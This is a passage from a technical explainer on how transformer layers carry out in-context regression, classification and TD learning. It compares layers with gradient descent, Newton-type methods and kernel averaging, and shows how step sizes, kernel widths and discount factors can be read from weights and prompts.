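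Akyürek and colleagues studied the model's intermediate computations by training probes, small networks that predict a chosen quantity from a frozen model's activations. In a four-dimensional task, the probes could recover the sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. Two-layer probes did better than linear ones, so the model stores both quantities in a nonlinear form. As a control, they probed a transformer trained with the same task weights in every prompt, which therefore had nothing to learn in context. The probes recovered the sum much less accurately from this model.

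These probes show that the model computes quantities used in regression, but not whether it has a step size. Gradient descent also uses the sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$, which is the negative gradient at $w=0$ up to a factor of $N$, and it converges to the least-squares weights.

Hidden vectors of about 16 entries were enough for the trained models to make ridge-like predictions in eight dimensions, and about 32 entries were enough in sixteen. The construction stores a full matrix in a single token, which would take 64 entries in eight dimensions and 256 in sixteen, so the trained models probably don't do this.

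### Convergence with depth

The speed of convergence is more informative than the final prediction. For example, a gradient step might have a contraction factor of 0.9 in some direction, and the starting matrix of a Newton iteration might also leave 90% of the error there.

| Layers | Left by gradient descent | Left by Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 81% | 66% |
| 3 | 73% | 43% |
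| 4 | 66% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 53% | 0.1% |

The logarithm of the remaining error changes by the same amount in each gradient step, but doubles with each Newton iteration. The two methods are hard to distinguish in the first two layers and again after convergence, so the middle layers provide most of the evidence.

Errors along a single direction can't distinguish Newton's method from gradient descent, because gradient descent with step sizes that grow from layer to layer can produce the same errors. The first four Newton iterations in the table act like gradient steps of 0.10, 0.19, 0.34 and 0.57 at curvature 1, and 0.10, 0.20, 0.37 and 0.67 at curvature 0.5. Plain gradient descent would use the same step size at both curvatures within each layer, so this difference is evidence against gradient descent.

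The condition number gives another test. This table shows how many steps each method needs to guarantee that at most 1% of the error is left in any direction:

| Condition number | Equal gradient steps | Best unequal gradient steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 231 | 27 | 8 |

The Newton iterations start from the best constant gradient step. Separate layers can learn different step sizes, so comparing a model only with equal gradient steps would exaggerate its difference from gradient descent.

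### Evidence from deep transformers

Fu and colleagues made this comparison for a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention, 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They froze the model and trained a new readout for each layer. They then looked for the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, whose prediction errors were most similar to each layer's.

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the model grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The similarity scores alone would have been weak evidence, because the model's errors were similar to those of both methods, with a cosine similarity of 0.991 for Newton's iteration and 0.957 for gradient descent. Retraining the readouts doesn't explain the progress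 either, since in an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, a retrained readout on the first layer predicted as well as the full ten-layer model.

However, retrained readouts should not be used to measure step sizes. After one gradient step from zero, the prediction is proportional to $\eta$, so a new readout can rescale it. For standard Gaussian inputs with ten examples in ten dimensions, the retrained readout would rescale any non-zero step size to the optimal 0.476.

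In another experiment, half of the input directions had a variance of 100 and half had a variance of 1. Each prompt used new random directions, so no stored preconditioner could fit them all. The transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had with equal variances, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. (The equal-variance task is also hard, because prompts with about 20 examples in 20 dimensions have some curvatures close to zero.) If curvatures can lie anywhere between 1 and 100, twelve gradient steps leave up to 18% of the error, even if the size of each step is chosen optimally. So it is very unlikely that each layer of this model takes one plain gradient step.

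BFGS, a method that estimates the inverse curvature from successive gradients, also matched the layers' progress, so the evidence doesn't single out Newton's iteration. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature as well as the gradient. They do prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers. With that construction, a 12-layer model would complete only four iterations, so the trained model must do something else.

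Giannou and colleagues studied linear attention without a softmax. Their construction runs $T$ Newton iterations in $T+3$ layers. They trained models of one to six layers on ten-dimensional prompts with 50 examples. They then compared the models' outputs with those of Newton's iteration and a third-order version, which cubes the error at each iteration. The models' outputs lay between those of the two methods.

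They explain this by counting powers of the matrix to be inverted. A linear attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, so two layers can produce at most the ninth power. Two Newton iterations reach the seventh power and two third-order iterations reach the seventeenth, so the model can't match the third-order method. Plain gradient descent adds only one power per layer. This limit doesn't apply to the softmax model of Fu and colleagues, which may be why each of its layers could match three Newton iterations.

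The linear-attention result is weaker evidence than the softmax one. Adding layers after the fourth hardly reduced the loss, so the growth with depth is visible over only a few layers. Giannou and colleagues attribute this small improvement to difficulties in training. They also didn't plot GD++ as an alternative. Outside the training range, the models no longer followed the underlying linear function, so no method that applies fitted linear weights to the query describes them there.

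### A layer built to solve least squares

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead built a least-squares solver into the architecture. They reasoned that if ordinary layers approximate least squares, a layer that computes it exactly should do at least as well. They called this layer the mesa-layer, after "mesa-optimization", in which a model acquires an optimisation algorithm through training.

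The mesa-layer treats keys as inputs and values as targets. At position $t$ it applies the following matrix to the query:

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\;\frac12\sum_{i\le t}\lVert v_i-\Phi k_i\rVert^2+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\le t}k_ik_i^\top+\rho I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Each head learns its own $\rho$, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse from one position to the next. This adds two vector-matrix and two vector-vector products per position to standard attention. The updates have to run in sequence, which makes training slower on current hardware.

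As $\rho$ grows, the inverse approaches $I/\rho$, and the mesa-layer turns into linear attention with a step size of $N/\rho$. With $\rho=100$, it predicts 0.286 on the small prompt, while a gradient step of 0.02 predicts 0.3. For practical purposes, a strongly regularised solver can therefore be treated as a layer with a small learning rate.

The test task was to predict the next state in a sequence where each state is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the models had to learn it in context. A single trained layer of linear attention matched one gradient step with a learned step size and learned starting weights. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads a one-layer linear transformer to such a step, under a condition on the distribution of the sequence's first element.

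A single mesa-layer did much better than that one layer, and six layers of linear attention nearly matched it. The best model had only two layers, softmax attention followed by a mesa-layer, and did better than a standard seven-layer transformer. The similar losses show that deeper transformers approach the least-squares solution, but don't show how they do it.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the preconditioned input $(S+\rho I)^{-1}x$, which plain gradient descent never computes. These probes became more accurate in deeper layers, as did probes for the next state, so the models seem to correct for curvature while they improve their predictions. In the six-layer linear model, the researchers could replace 3,200 parameters per head and layer with 16 and see almost no change in performance, but the simplified model was still too convoluted for them to identify the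 algorithm exactly.

They also constructed a model that spends its early layers approximating the preconditioned input and takes a single gradient step at the end. In its simplest form, the approximation is a truncated series:

$$(\eta/N)\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(I-\eta H)^j\,x.$$

The final prediction is then the same as that of $k$ plain gradient steps. With $\eta=0.1$ and $k=3$, both predict 3.47 on the small prompt. Gradient descent predicts 1.5 and 2.63 after its first two steps, but the construction's prediction stays at zero until the last layer, so reading the prediction between layers distinguishes them.

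A refined version of the construction has step sizes and momentum terms that differ between layers. When these were tuned for the lowest loss, its performance closely matched that of trained transformers of equal depth. The construction uses these step sizes to compute the preconditioned input, a calculation that doesn't involve the outputs $y_i$. Someone who found one of them in the weights could easily mistake it for the learning rate of the regression.

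### Fitted step sizes and other hard cases

If a model leaves a fraction $f$ of the error in a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the fitted step size is $(1-f)/\lambda$. We can calculate this for every solver:

| Solver | Fitted step size | At $\lambda=1$ | At $\lambda=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, $\eta=0.1$ | $\eta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two Newton iterations from $\eta=0.1$ | $\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda)^4\big)/\lambda$ | 0.344 | 0.273 |
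| Ridge regression, $\rho=1$, $N=2$ | $N/(N\lambda+\rho)$ | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Least squares | $1/\lambda$ | 1 | 0.4 |

Only the gradient step has the same value at both curvatures. So we need to fit the step size separately at several curvatures and check that it stays constant, for example by using queries along different eigenvectors of the prompt's curvature matrix. A model that takes several plain gradient steps passes this check when each layer is tested separately but fails when the whole model is tested, because the step size fitted to several steps together changes with curvature, as in the Newton row.

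A stored preconditioner can cause the opposite mistake, making a single gradient step look like a closed-form solver. If all training prompts have the same input covariance and many examples, one layer can remove almost all the error. We can distinguish the two by changing the covariance. Suppose the layer has learned steps of 0.4 and 10 for directions with variances of 2.5 and 0.1, and we swap the two variances. With long prompts, the contraction factors change from zero in both directions to 0.96 and $-24$, whereas least squares would still leave no error. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* reports the same weakness when the covariance is rotated gradually, with the loss increasing with the angle at every depth.

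In this theory, the simplified model matches plain gradient descent when the input variances are equal. This doesn't contradict the evidence for second-order methods, because the model's layers can update the predictions but not the inputs, so it could not have learned Newton's iteration or GD++.

GD++ is harder to classify because it has an explicit step size but can still converge quadratically. With $g=1/3$, its input transformation changes curvatures of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 to 0.441, 0.444 and 0.441, so a spread of 10% shrinks to less than 1%. A gradient step of size 1 in the first layer leaves up to 10% of the error, and a step of 2.25 in the second layer leaves less than 0.8% of that remaining error. Repeating the transformation with suitable values of $g$ roughly squares the spread each time.

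Rapid convergence therefore rules out plain gradient descent, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a learning rate. Fu and colleagues note that later work found a variant of gradient descent with second-order convergence rates. For a model like this, we should measure the transformed inputs at each layer and fit the step size to them. If the fitted value is constant across curvatures, the layer has a step size even though the whole model converges like Newton's method.

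Some second-order methods also compute a step size from the prompt. For logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, Giannou and colleagues constructed a transformer that runs damped Newton's method. It multiplies each Newton step by

$$\frac{2\sqrt\mu}{2\sqrt\mu+\delta},\qquad \delta=\sqrt{\nabla f^\top(\nabla^2f)^{-1}\nabla f},$$

where $f$ is the loss and $\mu$ the strength of its penalty on large weights. With $\mu=0.1$, the multiplier is 0.5 when $\delta=0.63$ and rises to 0.91 when $\delta=0.063$, so the steps approach full Newton steps near the minimum. The feed-forward layers approximate this multiplier from the current gradient and curvature. The model has a genuine step size, but it is an activation that changes with the prompt and from one step to the next, so reading the weights alone can't give its value.

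## Accounting for softmax and context length

In damped Newton's method, the feed-forward layers compute a multiplier from the prompt, so the step size depends on the prompt. In linear attention, the number of examples can change the step size even without this computation.

### Summing and averaging over examples

A linear attention layer that sums over its examples stores $\eta/n$ in its weights, so its step size grows in proportion to prompt length. The layer that learned a step size of 0.784 from prompts of 40 examples in ten dimensions stores $0.784/40=0.0196$. With 120 examples, its step size becomes $120\times0.0196=2.35$. The average curvature is still 1, so a typical contraction factor is $1-2.35=-1.35$.

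For noiseless Gaussian prompts in ten dimensions, a step of size $\eta$ leaves a share $1-2\eta+\eta^2(n+11)/n$ of the squared error:

| Examples | Step when summing | Error left | Step when averaging | Error left | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.196 | 68.9% | 0.784 | 72.3% | 52.4% |
| 40 | 0.784 | 21.6% | 0.784 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 120 | 2.35 | 234% | 0.784 | 10.3% | 8.4% |

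Predicting zero leaves 100%, so the summing layer does worse than predicting zero at 120 examples, as it does at every context length above 91.

Dividing by the actual number of examples keeps the step size at 0.784, which prevents the overshoot. But the best step size grows with context length. At 120 examples it is 0.916, and on very long prompts the averaging layer still leaves 4.7% of the error, while the best step size would leave none. On prompts of ten examples, averaging is slightly worse than summing, because the best step is smaller for short prompts and summing happens to give a smaller step. Dividing by $n+11$ instead of $n$ would give the best step size at every length. The layers in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* divide by context length, and their best step size still varies with the ratio of examples to dimensions, the noise and the depth.

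Dividing by length also doesn't guarantee that a step will keep working when repeated. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) train a single averaged step and repeat it at inference. Without noise, their formula requires 3.5 pretraining tasks per dimension for the repetitions to converge when there are twice as many examples as dimensions, and about 1.6 when there are four times as many. A preconditioner learned from fewer tasks contains errors that eventually grow with each repetition, even though training and test prompts have the same length.

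### Softmax with small scores

Softmax weights sum to one, so softmax attention averages over the examples without a separate division. But it also changes the update. Suppose one head has value gain $v$ and score gain $s$, and the query attends only to the $n$ examples. Its prediction is

$$\hat y = v\sum_i p_i\,y_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(s\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})}{\sum_j \exp(s\,x_j^\top x_{\text{query}})}.$$

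When the scores are small, each exponential is approximately $1+s\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, and their sum is approximately $n(1+s\,\bar x^\top x_{\text{query}})$, where $\bar x$ is the average input. Dividing one by the other and keeping only terms of first order in $s$ gives

$$p_i\approx\frac1n\left(1+s\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_{\text{query}}\right),\qquad \hat y\approx v\,\bar y+\frac{vs}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_{\text{query}}.$$

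The first term is the average output multiplied by the value gain. It doesn't depend on the query and isn't part of a gradient step. The second term is a gradient step from zero on centred inputs, with step size $vs$.

On the small prompt with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query $x=3$, a head with gains $v=10$ and $s=0.05$ predicts 30.75. The average contributes 30 and the gradient-like term only 0.75. A plain gradient step with the same step size, 0.5, would predict 7.5. The gradient-like term is smaller because it uses centred inputs, and the two inputs are closer to their average of 1.5 than to zero.

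With zero-mean inputs, centring has little effect on long prompts, but the average term can still be a problem. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained softmax layers on prompts with five-dimensional inputs, 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.1, scaling the task weights so that the noiseless outputs have variance 1. The average of the 40 outputs then has a variance of 0.0275. A single head with a score gain of 0.13 would need a value gain of about 6.8 to reach a good step size, which would raise the variance of the average term to 1.3, more than the variance of the target.

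The trained single head instead had a larger score gain, about 0.52, and a value gain of about 1.42. This limits the average term, but the scores are then too large for the expansion to be accurate.

### Pairs of heads

Two heads can cancel the average term if one has gains $v$ and $s$ and the other has $-v$ and $-s$. Their gradient-like terms then add up to a step size of $2vs$. The other terms with even powers of $s$ also cancel, so the next correction is third order in $s$.

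He and colleagues found this pattern in two-head models trained from ordinary random weights. The score gains $s_h$ were about $\pm0.13$ and the value gains $v_h$ about $\pm3.5$. As with several linear heads, the layer's step size is the sum of the products $v_hs_h$, which here is $2\times0.13\times3.5=0.91$. In a four-head model, one head was positive, two negative heads shared the opposite role, and the fourth had almost no effect. The sum was the same as with two heads.

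For this data, He and colleagues derive a step size of

$$\frac{1}{1+(1+\sigma^2)\,d/n}=\frac{40}{45.5}=0.879,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The optimal step size derived earlier for linear attention would be $40/46.5=0.860$. The denominators differ by exactly 1, and this isn't an approximation error. Repeating the earlier derivation with centred inputs gives $n/(n+d+s_0)$ in place of $n/(n+d+1+s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the ratio of noise variance to task-weight variance. The measured 0.91 is close to either value, given that the gains are rounded.

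With these settings, their approximate formula for the loss implies that the best single head leaves about 27% of the squared error and the best pair about 12%. An exact calculation for the pair with very small scores gives 14%. Both kinds of model kept improving on prompts longer than the 40 examples used in training. The pair's step size still doesn't adapt to length, so the pair has the same mismatch as an averaging linear layer.

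Training determined the product of the score and value gains much more precisely than it determined either gain. The product came close to its final value early in training. The score gains then shrank while the value gains kept growing, and the final size of both gains depended on the optimiser's learning rate, the batch size and the number of training steps. He et al. attribute this to a long valley in the loss, along which a smaller score gain and a larger value gain give almost the same predictions.

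### Larger scores and the kernel width

The difference between the gains becomes visible when the scores are large. To show this, we extend the small prompt by $(-1,-2)$ and $(-2,-4)$, so that both averages are zero. The product of the gains is 0.5 in each of the three heads below.

| Value gain | Score gain | Linear attention at $x=3$ | Softmax attention at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 7.5 | 7.39 |
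| 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.57 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.40 |

In the last row, nearly all the attention is on the example $(2,4)$, so the head returns that example's output times the value gain. Raising the score gain further would have no visible effect.

To see what the score gain does in general, we can rewrite the score as

$$s\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}=-\frac s2\lVert x_i-x_{\text{query}}\rVert^2+\frac s2\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\frac s2\lVert x_{\text{query}}\rVert^2 .$$

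The last term is the same for every example, so it cancels in the softmax. If all inputs have the same length, the second term cancels as well. The attention weight is then proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_{\text{query}}\rVert^2/2\sigma_k^2)$, a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k^2=1/s$. The kernel is a measure of similarity that falls with distance, so the head averages the outputs of nearby examples, which statisticians call the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. A larger score gain narrows the neighbourhood, and the value gain scales the result.

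We can measure the two gains separately by changing the prompt. If the scores don't depend on the outputs, adding a constant $b$ to every output shifts the prediction by exactly $vb$, because the attention weights sum to one. On the original two-example prompt, adding 1 to both outputs raises the prediction from 3.64 to 4.64 for a head with $v=1$ and $s=0.5$, and from 6.72 to 8.72 for a head with $v=2$ and $s=0.25$. The slope of the prediction for queries near zero then gives the product $vs$, and dividing by $v$ gives $s$. In linear attention, adding the constant changes the prediction by an amount that depends only on the product, so it can't separate the two gains.

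For a balanced pair of heads, the constant cancels, so we can instead move the query far out in one direction. The prediction then levels off at $v$ times the difference between the outputs of the examples at the two extremes along that direction.

The kernel width can't be measured on some prompts. If the inputs are Gaussian with unit variance, exponential weighting shifts their average to $s\,x_{\text{query}}$, so on a very long noiseless prompt the head predicts $vs\,w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ whatever the width, exactly like a gradient step on a well-conditioned problem. Measuring the width therefore requires short prompts or non-Gaussian inputs.

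Pretraining sets the width of the attention window to suit the tasks. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a softmax head with a value gain of 1, the best width depends on how fast the target functions change and how noisy their outputs are. A wide window averages away more noise but includes distant examples with different outputs. For constant functions, the best score gain is zero, which weights all examples equally. For functions that change very fast, the head should attend only to the nearest example.

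This adaptation happens during training, and the head doesn't estimate the smoothness of each new prompt. Collins and colleagues show that performance gets worse when the test functions differ from the training functions only in smoothness. When the tasks are linear functions that depend on a few shared directions, the best score matrix removes the other directions, as a preconditioner with zero entries would.

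Noise widens the best window, so the score gain falls. It also shrinks the best gradient step, so we can't infer from a weaker response on noisy tasks whether training changed a step size or a window width.

A score gain can also grow throughout training without a growing step size. Le, Lok and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, train a head to estimate the threshold below which examples have a positive label. The head returns an average of the inputs, weighted by scores that are higher for positive labels and large values. As the scores grow, this average approaches the largest positive example, which is a good estimate of the threshold. In their analysis with unlimited data, the gain on the inputs grows in proportion to $t^{1/4}$ after training time $t$, and the error shrinks at the matching rate. The gain controls how precise the estimate is, and the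 rule the head approximates has no learning rate.

### A step size that depends on the query

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, interpret the same kernel average as a gradient step with a variable step size. In their classification task, each prompt is based on five random class vectors on the unit sphere, which the model doesn't see, and contains 100 labelled points, 20 from each class. A point belongs to the class whose vector is nearest. The model must predict the class probabilities for a new point.

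A linear classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, gives the logits

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}},$$

where $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. (The gradient also contains a term that is equal for all classes, which the final softmax cancels.) Kernel gradient descent replaces the dot product with a kernel $k(x_i,x_{\text{query}})$, so the model can learn curved boundaries between classes.

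Softmax attention with value gain $c_\eta$ produces the logits $c_\eta\sum_i p_i y_i$. For inputs of length 1, this equals a kernel gradient step with the step size

$$\eta(X)=\frac{c_\eta\,n\,e^{1/\sigma_k^2}}{\sum_i e^{x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}/\sigma_k^2}}=\frac{c_\eta}{\frac1n\sum_i k(x_i,x_{\text{query}})} .$$

The denominator on the right is the average similarity between the query and the examples. Examples close to the query raise this average, which shrinks the step. The weights determine only $c_\eta$ and the width, which Dragutinović and colleagues express using a second constant $c_\sigma$, as $\sigma_k^2=\sqrt{d+C}/c_\sigma$ for $C$ classes.

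Suppose $c_\eta=7.15$ and the query has five very close neighbours among its 100 examples, while the others are too far away to matter. The average similarity is 0.05 and the step size is 143. With 20 close neighbours, the step size falls to about 36. In both cases the logits add up to 7.15, divided among the close neighbours.

If 12 of the 20 neighbours belong to one class and eight to another, the model gives the larger class a probability of 78%. A fixed step size of 143 would give it 99.7%, which is far too confident for such a close split. Crowded regions often contain a mix of classes in this task, because every class contributes the same number of points and neighbouring classes place theirs in the same small area.

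To test this directly, Dragutinović and colleagues selected 3,996 two-dimensional contexts with crowded and sparse regions and placed the query in one or the other. The best fixed step size differed between the two positions, so a single value could only be a compromise between them. The formula gave a smaller step size in the crowded regions, as required.

They compared trained layers with this algorithm the same way von Oswald and colleagues had for linear regression. For five-dimensional inputs, they measured differences in the predictions and in their sensitivity to the query over 100 contexts. Across 512 contexts, they also compared the loss, the probability of the correct class and the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. The trained layers and the algorithm agreed closely on every measure. As in the regression experiments, agreement alone doesn't show where the trained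 layer stores its constants.

The evidence from the weights is stronger. In a three-dimensional model, Dragutinović and colleagues read $c_\sigma=31.07$ from the score path and $c_\eta=7.15$ from the value path, after removing constants that the final softmax cancels. The formula reproduced the model's predictions with these values, but showed clearly visible differences from them with $c_\sigma=25$ and $c_\eta=5$.

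The agreement was worse in ten dimensions, where $c_\eta$ was still growing when training ended. Its best value, found by direct search, was about 8,000. The loss and accuracy curves could look flat while the constants were still changing, so a flat loss curve doesn't mean that the step size has converged.

Some runs learned a different algorithm, in which the head attends to the most distant examples and subtracts their labels. The head's score and value gains are both negative. Reversing both signs doesn't change the output in linear attention, but with softmax it changes which examples the head attends to.

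They also tested the adaptive step size and the kernel width separately, by comparing four models:

| Model | Learned or tuned width | Adaptive step size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | No | No | Worse than full softmax attention |
| Softmax attention with $\sigma_k^2=1$ | No | Yes | Adaptive step helped little |
| Kernel gradient step with fixed $\eta$ | Yes | No | Accuracy almost equal to full softmax, higher loss |
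| Full softmax attention | Yes | Yes | Lowest loss |

The accuracy is equal because the step size in the formula multiplies the logits of all classes by the same positive number, so for a given width it can't change which class ranks first. It changes only the model's confidence, which affects the loss. An experiment that records only accuracy therefore can't detect the step size of such a model.

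Whether $\eta(X)$ should be called a learning rate is debatable. In gradient descent, the update to the classifier is complete before the query arrives, but here two queries on the same prompt get different step sizes, so there is no single updated classifier. For a single step from zero, the Nadaraya–Watson description gives identical predictions without using a gradient, so no experiment on the predictions can distinguish the two descriptions. Under either description, the constants to report are the value gain and the kernel width, because a single fitted step size would depend on where the queries lie.

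### Noise and the step size in linear attention

Linear attention with more than one layer can also adapt its step size to the prompt. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) trained models of one to seven layers on regression prompts with different, unknown noise levels, which require different step sizes.

Four numbers describe a layer with diagonal weights. The first, $\omega_{yx}$, is the ordinary step, and the second is the curvature correction of GD++. The third, $\omega_{yy}$, multiplies everything in the output slot by $1+\omega_{yy}\sum_i y_i^2$. The fourth, $\omega_{xy}$, adds information about the outputs to the inputs.

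To explain the fourth number, they consider a first layer that has only $\omega_{xy}$ and a second that has only $\omega_{yx}$. They derive the step size

$$-\omega_{yx}\left(1+\omega_{xy}\sum_i r_i^2\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the part of output $i$ that least squares can't explain. If $\omega_{xy}$ is negative, more noise means a smaller step. For the averaged loss, we have to multiply this number by $n$.

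This derivation neglects a term that is usually larger than the one it keeps. We can avoid the approximation by following the layers directly. The first layer changes each input to $x_i+\omega_{xy}\,y_i\sum_j y_jx_j$ and leaves the query alone, because the query's output slot contains zero. The sum that the second layer needs is then

$$\sum_i y_i\Big(x_i+\omega_{xy}\,y_i\sum_j y_jx_j\Big)=\Big(1+\omega_{xy}\sum_i y_i^2\Big)\sum_j y_jx_j .$$

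The exact step size therefore depends on the sum of squared outputs, which includes both signal and noise. With $\omega_{xy}=-0.01$, the factor for the small prompt is 0.8. Doubling both outputs reduces it to 0.2, even though there is no noise, and tripling them makes it $-0.8$, which reverses the step.

A two-layer model therefore estimates the noise level poorly. In Vladymyrov and colleagues' experiments, with 20 examples in ten dimensions, the sum of squares averages 220 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and 380 when it has a standard deviation of 3. But even without noise, the sum varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 113. Later layers could do better, because earlier steps have already removed much of the signal from the residuals in the context tokens.

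The experiments fit this explanation. Two-layer models behaved as if every prompt had the same intermediate noise level, while models with three or more layers improved quickly across the whole range. Models with at least five layers matched or beat ridge regression that used a tuned estimate of each prompt's noise. GD++ models, which lack $\omega_{xy}$ and $\omega_{yy}$, performed about as well as ridge regression with a constant noise estimate.

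This comparison shows that the extra numbers matter, but it doesn't identify an adaptive step size as the cause. Shrinking the output slot through $\omega_{yy}$ after a single step has the same effect on the prediction as taking a smaller step. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, for very long prompts with two possible noise levels, a gradient step followed by this rescaling is enough for the best prediction. A one-head layer also can't set the two mechanisms independently, because the product of $\omega_{xy}$ and $\omega_{yx}$ must equal the product of $\omega_{yy}$ and the curvature number. A layer that takes a step and has a non-zero $\omega_{xy}$ therefore rescales its outputs too. The researchers didn't measure the two contributions separately in their trained models.

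### Masks and normalisation layers

A mask determines which tokens can attend to which. In linear attention, a query with a zero in its output slot can attend to itself without changing the result. In softmax attention, attending to itself does change the result, because the query's own score enters the denominator. On the two-example prompt, a head with gains 1 and 0.5 predicts 3.64 if it excludes the query and 0.78 if it includes it. The mask used by He and colleagues excludes each token from its own attention. In a standard transformer, tokens attend to themselves, so the softmax formulas above need the query's term added to the denominator.

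Most language models use a causal mask, which lets tokens attend only to themselves and earlier positions. Dragutinović and colleagues note that the mask doesn't matter for their one-layer model, since the query comes last and can attend to every example. In deeper models, the mask also changes how the context tokens are updated. If a linear layer that multiplies its sum by 0.05 processes the small prompt without a mask, the outputs 2 and 4 become 1.5 and 3, matching a gradient step of size 0.1. With a causal mask, they become 1.9 and 3, because the first example can't attend to the second. No single change to the weight $w$ produces both residuals, so the next layer doesn't continue an ordinary gradient descent.

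Normalisation layers affect the kernel interpretation, which requires inputs of equal length. When lengths differ, longer inputs get more attention. A query at $x=1$ coincides with the first example of the small prompt, but a head with a score gain of 0.5 still gives 62% of its attention to the longer second example. Dragutinović and colleagues justify assuming equal lengths by pointing to the normalisation layers in most transformers. Their own models have no such layers and receive inputs that already have length 1, and He and colleagues also leave normalisation out.

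The learned gain of a normalisation layer also affects the width. Doubling it quadruples the scores and halves $\sigma_k$.

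## Finding the step size and discount in in-context TD learning

A TD update has two parameters, the step size $\alpha$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. In Wang and colleagues' constructed transformer, the weights set the step size and the prompt sets the discount. But trained weights can also alter the discount, so we have to check both the weights and the prompt to find it.

### One layer as one TD step

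Each context token in the construction describes one transition. It contains the features of the current state, the features of the next state multiplied by $\gamma$, and the reward. The last token contains the features $\phi_q$ of the query state, followed by zeros:

$$Z_0=\begin{pmatrix}\phi_0&\cdots&\phi_{n-1}&\phi_q\\ \gamma\phi_1&\cdots&\gamma\phi_n&0\\ R_1&\cdots&R_n&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A layer adds $\frac1n PZM(Z^\top QZ)$ to $Z$, where $P$ is the value path, $Q$ is the score path and the mask $M$ stops all tokens from attending to the query. The weights are

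$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}-C^\top&C^\top&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The value path copies the reward slot and nothing else. The score path gives transition $j$ the score $\phi_j^\top C^\top(\gamma\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i)$ at token $i$. If $u_j$ is the current content of the reward slot of transition $j$, the layer adds

$$\Delta w^\top(\gamma\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i),\qquad \Delta w=\frac1n\,C\sum_j u_j\phi_j,$$

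to the reward slot of token $i$. That slot starts at $R_{i+1}$. After several layers have added their weight changes, it contains $R_{i+1}+\gamma w^\top\phi_{i+1}-w^\top\phi_i$, which is the TD error under the current weights $w$. The next layer therefore has the TD errors it needs, just as each layer in the regression construction has the residuals. The query token has no next state, so its slot accumulates $-w^\top\phi_q$, and the readout reverses the sign.

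Wang and colleagues prove that each layer performs one batch TD(0) update, $w\leftarrow w+\frac1n C\sum_j\delta_j\phi_j$, for any choice of $C$ in each layer and any query state. If $C=\alpha I$, the step size is $\alpha$. Any other $C$ acts as a preconditioner. In a numerical check, the transformer and the TD formula differed by only about $10^{-10}$ after 40 layers.

### How the weights can change the discount

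None of these weights contains $\gamma$, because the next-state features in the prompt are already multiplied by it. If we write a prompt with $\gamma=0.5$ instead of 0.9, the same weights run TD with a discount of 0.5. If the prompt gave the next-state features without this factor, the weights would have to include the discount.

They could do so through the two blocks of the score path. Suppose the corner of $P$ is $p$ and the blocks of $Q$ are $-aI$ and $bI$, not necessarily of equal size. The query only uses the first block, so $\Delta w=\frac{pa}{n}\sum_j u_j\phi_j$ and the step size is $\alpha=pa$. The change to a context token is then

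$$\frac pn\sum_j u_j\,\phi_j^\top(b\gamma\phi_{i+1}-a\phi_i)=\Delta w^\top\left(\frac ba\,\gamma\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i\right).$$

The model therefore runs TD with an effective discount of $\gamma b/a$. If the prompt uses a discount of 0.9 and $b$ is 20% smaller than $a$, the effective discount is 0.72. Multiplying $P$ by a constant and dividing $Q$ by the same constant changes neither $pa$ nor $b/a$, so both are meaningful properties of the layer.

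If the layers have separate weights, each layer's ratio $b/a$ applies to that layer's weight change. The last layer's $b$ does not affect the prediction, because it changes only the context tokens, which no later layer uses.

### A two-state cycle

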